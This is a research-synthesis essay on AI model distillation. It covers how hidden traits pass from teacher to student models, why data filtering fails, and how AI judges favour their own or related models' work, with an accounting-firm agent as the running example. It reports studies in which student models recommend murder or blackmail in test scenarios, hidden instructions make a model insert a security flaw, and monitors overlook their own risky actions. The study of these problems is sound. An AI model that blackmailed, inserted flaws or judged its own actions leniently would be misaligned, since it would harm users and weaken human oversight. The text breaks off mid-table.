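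A third experiment was closer to ordinary distillation. The misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on school maths problems. Cloud and colleagues kept only solutions with the right answer, and had GPT-4.1 reject any that showed signs of misalignment. The two filters removed 56% of the solutions. After training on the rest, the student still gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 8% of the time, and some of these answers recommended murder.

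The teacher was itself a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, so this was close to having a teacher screen its own work. But the filter probably did not fail because the two models were related, since borderline solutions also looked harmless to the researchers who read them.

Cloud and colleagues also put the number data in GPT-4.1 nano's prompt instead of training the model on it, and the model's preferences did not move towards the teacher's. A model can therefore learn something from data in training that it cannot pick up by reading the same data, so an advisor that reads through a training set to judge whether it is safe could miss what a model would learn from it.

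### Why the student must start where the teacher did

The owl-preferring teacher's numbers passed on its preference only to closely related models. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano had no reliable effect on Qwen2.5-7B or the larger GPT-4.1 models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were the only two different models that passed preferences to each other, and they reportedly share their initial weights. This suggests that the numbers contained no coded reference to owls, since an unrelated model should have been able to learn that too.

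Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. It concerns a teacher and a student that start with identical weights, where the teacher takes one small training step on any task. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, that step also improves the student at the teacher's task, except in the rare case where it is exactly perpendicular to the teacher's step.

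A toy model with two weights illustrates how a student can inherit a trait that its training data do not show. The model gives an input with features (x₁, x₂) the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The teacher and student start with the same weights. The teacher then trains on an owl question with features (1, 2), which raises its weights by 0.1 and 0.2. When both models score a list of numbers with features (1, 1), the teacher's score is 0.3 higher, and the student takes one training step to reduce the gap. With a learning rate of 0.1, each of the student's weights rises by 0.1 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.03. Its score on the owl question, which it never trained on, therefore rises by 0.03 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.09, compared with 0.5 for the teacher.

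To see that this was not luck, multiply the student's change in each weight by the teacher's change in the same weight and add the results:

0.03 × 0.1 + 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.009 = learning rate × gap²

A square is never negative, so the student cannot move away from the teacher overall. It can still move the wrong way on a particular question. On a question with features (3, −2), for example, the teacher's score fell by 0.1 and the student's rose by 0.03. The theorem covers the task the teacher trained on, and it doesn't predict how large the effect will be after the thousands of steps in a real training run. It also requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights. If a network started from different weights, the corrections that make its numbers more like the teacher's have no particular connection to owls.

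The same thing happened in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Cloud and colleagues gave the teacher extra, meaningless outputs, then trained a student to match only those outputs on random noise. The student learned to read digits with high accuracy, although its training data contained no digits or labels. This worked only if the student shared the teacher's starting weights or researchers had first matched its behaviour to the teacher's. Stanton and colleagues had found that sharing starting weights made no difference to how closely a student agreed with its teacher, but they trained their students on ordinary photographs, which already revealed a lot about the teacher's behaviour.

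An agent meets the condition whenever it and its advisor were trained from the same base model. An agent copied from its advisor's finished weights already has the advisor's traits, but subliminal learning could still matter later. If a developer trains a bad habit out of the agent and then trains the agent on the advisor's outputs for an unrelated task, the habit might return.

### Is it an artefact of cheap fine-tuning?

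Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on a particular shortcut. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a popular way to fine-tune a model without changing all its weights. It freezes each large table of weights W₀ and learns a small correction, the product of two narrow tables B and A:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

The rank r is the width of the narrow tables, and α scales the correction. A table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns holds 16 million numbers, but a rank-8 correction to it needs 64,000.

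Nief and colleagues repeated the animal experiments on open models at many ranks. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cat preference passed most strongly at rank 8, and the eagle, owl and wolf preferences at rank 64. The effect faded at very low and very high ranks, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The dolphin preference never passed.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student, trained under a prompt beginning "You are ChatGPT", named the wolf in 98% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in less than 1% with Qwen's standard prompt. So a hidden trait might never appear in an office whose instructions differ from those used in training, and a developer who tests under one prompt and deploys under another might miss it.

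In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for how the trait passes from teacher to student. A language model represents the text it is processing as lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. Blank and colleagues computed a steering vector by averaging the changes that the "you love cats" prompt made to the teacher's activations. When they added this vector to a model without the prompt, the numbers it generated passed the preference on. When they kept the prompt but removed the vector, the generated numbers passed on almost none of the preference.

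They found that the student learns a vector that points in nearly the same direction. Undoing the change training made in that direction removed more than half of the student's new preference. They don't claim that the vector explains everything.

This account explains why a trait can survive filtering and why it doesn't pass to a different model. A steering vector has some effects that people would recognise, such as talk of cats, and others that are quirks of the model, such as slightly favouring certain digits. A filter removes the first kind but leaves the second. A student with the same internal wiring can fit those quirks by learning the vector, which also brings the liking for cats. In a model with different wiring, fitting the quirks doesn't lead to a liking for cats. The account also predicts which traits will pass. Across 16 animals, students tended to learn the preferences that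 the vector could induce directly, and they never learned a preference for the four animals where the vector had no effect.

Blank and colleagues largely agree with Nief and colleagues on the facts, and they also failed to get subliminal learning with full fine-tuning in three models. A low-rank correction is well suited to adding a single direction, and Nief and colleagues found that the strongest direction in the correction accounted for most of the effect at ranks below 64.

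The word "artefact" may still be too strong. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on numbers from a cat-loving teacher, then used it to interpret prompts for an image generator. With the prompt "My favorite animal.", students trained with LoRA raised the share of cat pictures by 9.9 percentage points, and students with all their weights trained raised it by 21.4 points. The effect on the students' text answers also shrank only a little as the LoRA rank rose from 8 to 256.

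This evidence covers only one animal and two fully fine-tuned students, and the margins of error for the two methods overlap. Amjith and colleagues also used ten times as many training examples as the other two studies, and they counted pictures, while the other studies counted answers. Still, the result shows that full fine-tuning doesn't always prevent the effect. No one outside OpenAI can settle the question for the strongest results, because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

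### A blurred inheritance

Students often inherit a slightly different trait from the one their teacher had. Amjith and colleagues trained some students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named the cat 39% of the time, compared with 42% for students of a teacher that loved cats and 8% for the original model. They had picked up the subject of cats more than the teacher's attitude towards them. With the colour crimson, though, the teacher's attitude made a large difference to the students' answers.

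In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training a student on one trait changed its preference for 29 related traits. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75% of 900 cases, another trait increased more than the teacher's own.

If a student learns a mistake similar to its teacher's but not identical, the teacher might not make that mistake itself, so it has some chance of flagging it when it acts as the student's advisor. But a developer who tests the student only for the teacher's known faults could miss the new mistake.

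All these experiments concern preferences and general dispositions. None shows a precise false belief, such as the invoice rule, passing from teacher to student through unrelated numbers. If the accounting firm's agent has that rule, it more likely copied it from sessions that used it.

### Deleting the evidence doesn't remove the trait

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an informal report on a related problem. When developers find an unwanted habit in a model, they often search its training data for examples of the habit and delete them. The team had noticed that this works surprisingly badly and investigated why.

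It studied three habits of Gemini 3 Flash. The first was date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is 2026 when it summarises a recent document. The second was blackmail in a highly contrived test, where an agent handling a company's email has the chance to commit it. The third was expressing negative emotion after a user repeatedly says the model is wrong.

The team took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data and collected several sets of answers to them. One set was the original answers from that data, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and the others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The team then trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set. Date confusion and blackmail persisted after training on Gemini's answers but not after training on the original answers. The prompts were the same, so the difference had to come from the answers.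 Negative emotion, by contrast, hardly depended on which model was the teacher.

Next, the team looked for the answers responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, the answer from Gemini or Olmo mentioned a date. The team tried replacing these answers and also tried deleting the prompts altogether:

| The 734 prompts with dates | The other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Yes |
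| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | No |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Yes |

Blackmail followed the same pattern, with 540 prompts that had led to role-play. Replacing under a tenth of the answers stopped the blackmail, but deleting the same prompts made almost no difference.

A student that never sees a dated document in training relies on what it learned from the remaining answers when it meets one, and those answers all came from the same teacher. A replacement answer instead shows it another way to behave. Google DeepMind doesn't know exactly what the student generalises from. The remaining answers may contain faint versions of the habit, or the student may infer what kind of assistant would write them and behave like that assistant in all its answers.

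The accounting firm could have the same problem. If the developer deleted every session about retention periods, the agent might still have trained on sessions in which the teacher used the last invoice to sort clients, close accounts and write summaries. It could then easily make the mistake of counting retention periods from the last invoice too. Adding a few hundred sessions that count from the end of the work would help more than the deletion.

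Google DeepMind counts these results as evidence against subliminal learning as the cause, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. This argument is weaker for two models from one family, since Cloud and colleagues found that subliminal learning can happen without shared weights if the models behave similarly. However, students trained from Kimi and GLM, which come from other companies, also showed each habit roughly as much as their teachers did. So using a teacher with a different base model does not protect against this kind of inheritance, even though the need for a shared base model seemed to limit the danger.

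Olmo almost never noticed that it could blackmail anyone, so a student trained on Olmo's data might behave well only because it misses the opportunity. These students did notice the opportunity slightly less often than the other students, but even when they noticed it, they blackmailed less often.

### The same result with open models

An independent researcher repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. This report is also informal. The teacher, Google's Gemma 4, blackmailed in nearly every run of the test. The student, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, comes from a different model family. It trained on the teacher's answers to 20,000 general prompts, 844 of which involved role-play.

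| Nemotron student | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Before training on Gemma's answers | 4.7% |
| After training on all the answers | 25.8% |
| Role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Role-play answers rewritten by another model | 8.7% |

The 25.8% is an average over three training runs, which ranged from 21% to 31%. Even after training on answers rewritten by Qwen3.5-9B, the student blackmailed much more often than that model, which did so in 2% of its own runs. The rates apply only to a version of the test in which the agent's instructions give it a goal that conflicts with the company's plans.

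Smaller students rarely blackmailed after the same training. A pretrained Qwen model with 9 billion parameters did so in at most 1% of runs, and a Llama model with 3 billion did so in one of 30 runs. About half of the Llama model's responses in this test were gibberish, so it may have been too weak to carry out a plan. The Qwen model did engage with the scenario, which makes its low rate of blackmail harder to explain.

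Stricter filtering helped little. In a separate test on negative emotion, the researcher first removed about 1,000 of the 20,000 answers because a judging model had detected some distress in them. Combining the model's judgments from several passes removed about 2,000, but the student's average distress fell only from 0.68 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 10.

### A student that did not inherit censorship

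A student does not inherit every trait of its teacher. In July 2026, Semafor reported a study by CTGT, a San Francisco company that had trained a student on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model. The DeepSeek model refuses some politically sensitive questions and gives answers favourable to the Chinese government on others. When researchers asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, it answered that there was no evidence they existed. The student answered that the evidence shows the state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

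CTGT tested 152 pairs of prompts, each with a question about China and a similar question about something else, and had models from four American laboratories judge the answers. It concluded that the censorship had not carried over, but it studied only one teacher and one student and did not establish why. CTGT sells distilled models to banks and other regulated businesses, some of which hesitate to buy because they fear inherited traits. It says the models it sells do not use Chinese ones, but it still gains if customers stop worrying about what distillation passes on.

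The independent researcher who repeated the blackmail experiment got the opposite result with another pair of models. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of documented facts that are sensitive in China. The student, a small Llama model, denied about 1% before training and about 35% afterwards. Only 4 of the 20,000 training answers touched on sensitive Chinese topics, and the researcher had already removed those, so filtering could hardly have helped. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from a different model brought the rate down to about 5%.

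The two studies used different teachers, students, training data and tests, so each result could be right for its own case. Together they show that a firm has to test an agent to find out whether it has inherited a particular trait, because the agent's lineage alone is not enough to tell.

### When the teacher filters its own training data

A developer with thousands of recorded sessions needs an easy way to check them, and the teacher is an obvious choice. It could read each session it produced and discard the bad ones before the student is trained on them.

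With the invoice rule, the teacher may let its own errors through and also remove correct examples. If someone else had contributed a few sessions that correctly count from the end of the work, the teacher might reject them as mistakes, leaving a larger share of the training data wrong than before.

A subliminal trait does not show in the training data, so the teacher cannot recognise it there. Replacing the teacher with a stricter or less closely related reader wouldn't help much, because the misaligned model's maths solutions looked harmless to people too. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subliminal Learning* that filtering may be insufficient "even in principle". Changing the base model is a more promising defence against this kind of inheritance.

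Filtering can fail even if the filter makes no mistakes. In the Google DeepMind experiments, the team deleted the right prompts and the habits stayed. Replacing the answers to those prompts with better ones did work, but a teacher cannot do this by rewriting its own sessions if it would give the same answers again. In that case, the better answers have to come from a person, a reliable record or a model without the fault. A replacement model has faults of its own, but the agent did not learn those from the advisor, so it may be better able to notice them.

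Developers can also look for a trait in the student's weights instead of its data. Amjith and colleagues compared the change that LoRA training had made to each student with the directions that the base model uses for 12,688 English words. The exact name of the hidden trait was the best match for 24 of 30 students and among the top ten for all 30. The method needs neither the training data nor the teacher. But it needs the weights from before and after training, which a firm that rents its agent won't have. The traits in the main test were also single words such as "owl" and "teal", and no single word describes an error like counting six years from the wrong date.

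## Does a teacher judge its own student too kindly?

A teacher may share its student's mistakes, such as the invoice rule, but it may also go easy on the student because the student's work resembles its own. Either fault could lead the teacher to approve the student's deletion. They can be distinguished by having an unrelated agent propose the same deletion. A teacher that believes the rule would approve it again, while a teacher that only favours familiar work would be stricter.

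Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own answers. In preference leakage, a judge gives inflated scores to a student trained on data from the judge or a related model. At the accounting firm, this bias would matter most for questions that no rule settles, such as whether a letter to a client is clear enough to send.

### Three teachers judge each other's students

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned two smaller student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers separately, making three versions of each. They used pretrained students without instruction training so that the students would not have already learned from another model's answers.

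Next, pairs of versions answered the same questions, and the teachers picked the better answer. The questions came from two public tests, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805). On AlpacaEval, two of the Mistral students got these results:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

The preference leakage score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with its average from both judges. GPT-4o's student averages 45.95%, and Gemini's student averages 54.05%. Each does 9.15 points better than that with its own teacher. The score expresses both gains as shares of the averages and takes the mean:

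score = ½ × [(55.1 − 45.95)/45.95 + (63.2 − 54.05)/54.05] ≈ 18.4%

When two students are about evenly matched, as here, the score is close to the 18.3 points by which the judges differ. Both judges read the same answers, so a difference in quality alone cannot explain the score. If GPT-4o's student had simply been better, Gemini should have preferred it too.

The score doesn't show which judge is unfair. GPT-4o might be accurate and Gemini 18 points too generous to its student, or the other way round. To find out, three people compared answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions. Compared with their majority votes, Gemini favoured its students the most and Llama the least.

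These are the scores for every pair of teachers, averaged over the two tests:

| Teachers, each judging both students | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no preference for their own students over each other's. This could happen if both judges were fair, but also if both favored the same style, because each would then rate the other's student as highly as its own. If they do favor the same style, a firm that replaced one with the other as its advisor would still have a judge that favored its agent's style.

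### How close does the relationship have to be?

Li, Sun and colleagues varied the link between judge and student, using only the Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

| Who wrote the student's training data | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge, answering the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A student of the judge, answering different prompts | 22.3% |
| Another model from the judge's series | 8.9% |
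| A model from a different series by the same developer | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral model that had learned from the judge wrote the training data for a new Mistral model. The score barely fell, even though the new model never trained on the judge's own text. So an advisor might favour an agent trained on its text indirectly, through another model, nearly as much as one trained on it directly.

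The judges in the last row were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are older than the models that wrote the data. Their low score could mean that they had different preferences, or that weaker judges are less able to distinguish between the answers.

The training method also affected the score. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers gave the 23.6%, while direct preference optimization gave 5.2%. In the preference experiment, the student first learned from answers written by people, then produced its own pairs of answers, and the teacher marked the better one in each pair. The student learned directly from the teacher's verdicts but still gained little favour, which suggests that copied text matters more than learned preferences. Putting four of the teacher's answers in the prompt, without any training, gave −2.7%.

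Mixing in other data helps only gradually. Li, Sun and colleagues kept 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the teacher's answers and filled the rest of the training set with answers from people or from other models. The score rose with the teacher's share, and they found no level below which the effect clearly disappeared.

They also found that in three model families, the smallest students had the highest scores, perhaps because a small model mostly learns surface features such as format. But size isn't the only influence, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen students had higher scores than the 7-billion-parameter Mistral students for every pair of teachers.

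### Favour without recognition

The judges seemed unable to recognise their own students' answers, even though they favoured them. When Li, Sun and colleagues asked each judge whether its student had written an answer, the judges were right 41% to 53% of the time, which is about chance. They did no better when asked which of two answers was their student's. But a small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The answers evidently contained traces of the teacher that could influence a judge even when it could not identify the author.

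To see which traces mattered, the researchers had another model rewrite the answers while keeping their meaning. This test used Gemini 2.0 in place of Gemini 1.5. For the GPT and Gemini pair, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewriting removed style, 9.8% when it removed format and 11.2% when it changed the wording. For the Llama and Gemini pair, the score started at 18.8% and stayed at or above 14.5% with every kind of rewriting.

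The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as maths, and larger on writing and programming. The retention date has a definite answer, so favouritism probably adds little to the problem with the invoice rule. It matters more if the teacher reviews the agent's letters.

### Is the related answer simply better?

A judge that prefers its own answers, or its student's, may be right, because a strong model often writes the better answer and its student may have learned to do the same. To test whether the preference is justified, researchers can use questions with verifiable answers, or ask people which answer is better, and then look only at the cases where the judge preferred the worse answer.

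Human votes offer a rough check on leaderboards judged by a model. Vicuna, a family of open models distilled from OpenAI's GPT models, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model is the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote. Li, Sun and colleagues take this as a sign of preference leakage, but the average covers only three Vicuna models, and the two leaderboards use different questions.

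A judge that prefers its own worse answer may be unable to tell which answer is right, in which case it would accept other models' mistakes as well. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured how much of self-preference this explains. They collected questions on which the judge had given a worse answer than another model, and recorded how likely the judge was to prefer its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a different model and repeated the measurement. They counted only the difference between the two results as favouritism.

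For example, on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of winning on average, and other models' wrong answers about 43%. So 19 points of its self-preference depended on who had written the answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same test, the figures were 35.5% and 35.2%, so authorship made almost no difference. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported remained after the control. More of it tended to remain in larger models.

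The result held, with more uncertainty, when the researchers used only replacement answers that made the same mistake as the judge. This suggests that most of the time, the judge accepted the mistake because it made the same one itself, regardless of who wrote the answer. The accounting firm loses the client's file either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Hiding the author's identity or style could reduce favouritism, but a teacher that is wrong about the invoice rule needs better information about it.

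Roytburg and colleagues tested judges on their own answers, not their students', so their 10.4% figure doesn't apply directly to preference leakage. The two-judge score is also less exposed to this problem because the competing judges read identical answers, though it could still reflect differences in what the judges know.

Task difficulty can similarly mislead researchers when models judge agents. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a benchmark for models that evaluate the recorded work of agents, one evaluator was 9.1 points more accurate on its own recordings than on others, and another was 15.7 points less accurate. The paper attributes these gaps mainly to the fact that some models were given harder tasks to record.

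### Similar models without a family tie

A judge may favour a model that makes similar mistakes even if neither trained the other. Goel and colleagues developed a measure of this similarity called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It begins with how often two models would agree if each chose its answer at random according to its own probabilities. Take the earlier file A, where the teacher gave deleting, archiving and asking probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the student gave 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. They would agree with probability

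0.80 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.53

Averaging this over all questions gives the observed agreement. CAPA then subtracts the agreement to expect from two independent models that are equally good. If p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give the correct option, and every question has n options, then

chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(n − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

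A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent ones would, and a positive value means they agree more often. Treating each of the accounting firm's 10,000 two-way decisions as certain gives an observed agreement of 0.9704 and a chance agreement of 0.914. CAPA is therefore 0.0564/0.086, or about 0.66, which is almost the same as phi. With more than two options, the measures can differ because CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

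Goel and colleagues had models answer 8,707 difficult questions twice, once as multiple choice, to measure the models' similarity and accuracy, and once in free text. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%).

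All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of that reflects accuracy, since a good judge resembles other good models and should score them highly. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges and was still statistically significant for each.

The paper compares this to the bias of interviewers who favour candidates like themselves. But the judges had to rely on their own knowledge, so a judge would mark a wrong answer as correct whenever it shared the mistake. Similar models share more mistakes, which could produce the correlation without any favouritism. In either case, a firm choosing an advisor would want one with a low CAPA with its agent, and the developer's name alone is a poor guide to CAPA.

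### An action that looks like the judge's own

How a developer presents an action can also make a judge more lenient. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions such as code changes and emails. They presented the actions either in a fresh conversation as something the user had submitted, or as something the model had just done, earlier in the same response or in its previous turn.

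Models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own. In one experiment, hidden instructions tricked a model into adding a security flaw to code, and the model was five times as likely to approve that code when it appeared to be its own. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when the leak was its own previous action.

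The bias also made models worse at telling good work from bad. When GPT-5 rated its own code changes in a fresh conversation, it rated a working change above a broken one 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when the change was in its previous turn and 89% when it was in the same response as the rating. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 99% on the same changes, even when the conversation presented them as its own work. The bias was therefore strongest when the model had actually written what it was rating. Giving the model more time to reason did not reliably reduce the bias.

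Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, usually less than half a point on a ten-point scale. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that labels did change scores in a task with no correct answers, where judges scored selections made by models. Without labels, judges did not favour their own selections. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, even when the label was false. Labels may affect scores more in such a task because the judge has little else to go on, whereas a security flaw is visible in the code.

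At the accounting firm, the agent writes the actions and its teacher only reviews them, so the bias might be weak. But Khullar and colleagues did not test a judge on the work of its own student, which may look more familiar to the judge than another model's work. It is safer, and takes little extra work, for the developer to show the proposed action to the advisor in a fresh conversation, as part of the user's message, instead of asking the advisor to continue the agent's conversation. The results are another reason to test an advisor on the agent it will review, as Han recommends.

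### Do newer judges have the same bias?

The preference leakage experiments used judges from 2024, and some biases have faded since then. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that the best-known bias of model judges, favouring an answer because of its position, has almost disappeared from judges released in 2026. However, all five 2026 judges it tested were still biased by answer length.

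In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested something close to preference leakage with current models. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write 4,000 coaching conversations for dental hygiene students, then fine-tuned two small models, one Granite and one Qwen, on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored the small models' advice on seven measures, including correctness and safety. If Sonnet 5.5 favoured models trained on Claude's data, its scores should have risen relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the amount of that data grew.

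The expected change appeared in three of the 14 comparisons. In six, the scores moved clearly in the opposite direction, and in five there was no clear change. No measure showed the expected change in both students. On correctness, for example, Claude's lead over GPT grew from 0.06 to 0.17 for the Qwen student but shrank from 0.20 to 0.15 for the Granite student, on a scale from 0 to 1.

This is weak evidence that the bias has gone. Even the least-trained students had learned from about 900 of Claude's conversations, so any favour they had gained by then would not show up as a change. The judge was also a newer model than the one that wrote the data, and that relationship produced only a modest score in the 2024 experiments. No dental expert rated the advice, so nobody knows which judge was more accurate.

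Other recent work still finds that judges favour models from their own family. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, found a preference of 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points in nine of twelve combinations of judge and model. The largest was GPT-5's preference for answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4. The benchmark concerns models from the same family, so it doesn't show how a teacher judges its student, but it makes it risky to assume that newer judges are neutral.

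### Correcting a lenient judge

To avoid preference leakage, *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) used one judge to label the training data for a ranking system and another to evaluate the result. Under the independent judge, a distilled student scored 0.771 and its teacher 0.577. The paper suggests that the teacher had learned quirks of the labelling judge that the independent judge did not share. It acknowledges that using separate judges cannot remove what they have in common from pretraining.

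Adding more judges may not help either. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared judges with human voters and found that several judges tended to disagree with the voters on the same cases. A majority vote of five judges was no more accurate than the best single judge.

A developer can also keep the judge and correct its scores. Li, Sun and colleagues tested this on pairs of answers that people had already compared, where GPT-4 was the judge and one answer in each pair came from a related student. Their measure, error bias, is

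error bias = (share of the student's losses that the judge calls wins) − (share of the student's wins that the judge calls losses)

If the judge wrongly gave the student 30 of the 100 contests it lost and wrongly denied it 12 of the 100 it won, the error bias would be 18 points. A judge that made mistakes equally often in both directions would have an error bias of zero, however many mistakes it made.

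GPT-4 started at 17.8. Warning it to be impartial barely changed the figure (18.3), which makes sense if a judge doesn't recognise its students. Asking it to reason step by step lowered the figure to 15.6. Paraphrasing the answers gave 18.7, even though it had reduced the preference leakage score in the other experiment. Applying a single correction to every verdict raised the figure slightly, to 20.7. Contextual calibration reduced it the most, to 7.3, by estimating the bias separately for each kind of case from similar examples set aside for the purpose.

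The accounting firm could do something similar by collecting letters that people had already reviewed, measuring how much more leniently the teacher judged the agent's letters than other letters, and raising the standard for approval by that amount. This would help less with the invoice rule. If the teacher is as confident about wrong deletions as about correct ones, any standard strict enough to stop the wrong ones would stop the correct ones too.

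## Can a teacher spot in its student's work an error it would make itself?

In the example with 10,000 actions, the teacher missed all 300 inherited errors because it objected only when it would have acted differently. But an advisor checks a finished proposal, which can be easier than producing one. People who can't solve a hard Sudoku can still check a completed grid by looking for repeated digits. If the accounting firm's teacher can check a proposed deletion in a similar way, it may catch some of the errors it taught.

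Suppose the teacher flags 30% of the 300 inherited errors. It then catches 90 of them, and about 212 errors go uncaught instead of 302. Each additional ten percentage points would catch another 30. The teacher's value as an advisor depends heavily on this percentage, but most experiments have measured something slightly different.

### How a model filters its own answers

The usual measure is the generation-verification gap, which Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define as the accuracy a model gains when a checker throws out some of its answers. Let f(y | x) be the probability that the model f gives answer y to question x. Let w(x, y) be 1 if the checker g accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. Keeping only the accepted answers gives

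filtered f(y | x) = f(y | x) × w(x, y) / (sum over all answers y′ of f(y′ | x) × w(x, y′))

If J is average accuracy, then

gap(f, g) = J(filtered f) − J(f)

When f and g are the same model, the gap shows how much the model gains by checking its own work.

Suppose the firm asks its teacher ten times which folder belongs to Harman, and six of the answers are right. The teacher then reads each answer separately and accepts five of the right ones and one of the wrong ones. Five of the six accepted answers are right, so accuracy rises from 60% to 83%, a gap of 23 percentage points. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain by the largest possible gain. Here that is 23/40, or about 58%.

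In the experiments, each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each one. The smallest models gained almost nothing from this on maths problems. With some judging prompts, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in pretraining. When one model wrote the answers and another checked them, a more capable checker widened the gap and a more capable writer narrowed it, because a capable writer's errors are harder to detect.

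Asking an advisor to judge an answer in several different ways can help somewhat, although repeating the same question may add little. One method uses the probability the model gives to the word "Correct", another asks for a verdict after some reasoning, and a third asks for a score out of ten. For the largest Qwen-2 model, each method alone gave a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and requiring an answer to pass all three gave a gap of 3.7 points.

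### Why the gap is not the figure the firm needs

Filtering can raise accuracy only on questions that the model sometimes gets right. Suppose the firm asks its teacher ten times about the client with two years of late advisory work, and each time the teacher gives the wrong date, based on the last invoice. Whether the teacher then accepts all ten answers or rejects nine, every answer left is wrong, so accuracy after filtering is zero and the gap hasn't changed. Yet an advisor that rejected nine in ten of these deletions would be very useful.

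The firm needs to know how often the teacher flags an error that it would have made itself:

d = P(advisor flags the action | agent makes an error the advisor would also make)

If the advisor reviews every action in the example, the number of uncaught errors is 300 × (1 − d) + 2. The firm also has to compare d with the share of correct actions the advisor flags. An advisor that flagged 30% of all actions at random would have the same d of 30% but raise 2,850 false alarms on the agent's 9,500 correct actions.

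A large generation-verification gap can lead to a teacher that has trouble detecting its remaining errors. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models got more questions right at the first attempt, but given many attempts, they found the right answer to fewer questions than before. Song and colleagues suggest that the models may have settled on wrong answers to some questions because they filtered out the rare correct ones. An occasional error can then become a constant one that has already passed the model's own check.

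### A teacher that follows errors it can name

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* comes closer to the firm's situation, because the teacher reads its own student's work. In this 2026 study, the student was a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, already trained for 80 steps by on-policy distillation from a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The researchers took 150 of the student's wrong solutions to maths problems and cut each at eight points, from the start to about seven-eighths of the way through. The teacher then wrote 16 continuations from each cut.

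On 85 of the problems, the teacher succeeded at least half the time when it started from scratch. These are its results on those problems:

| How the teacher's continuation ended | From scratch | From the last cut |
|---|---|---|
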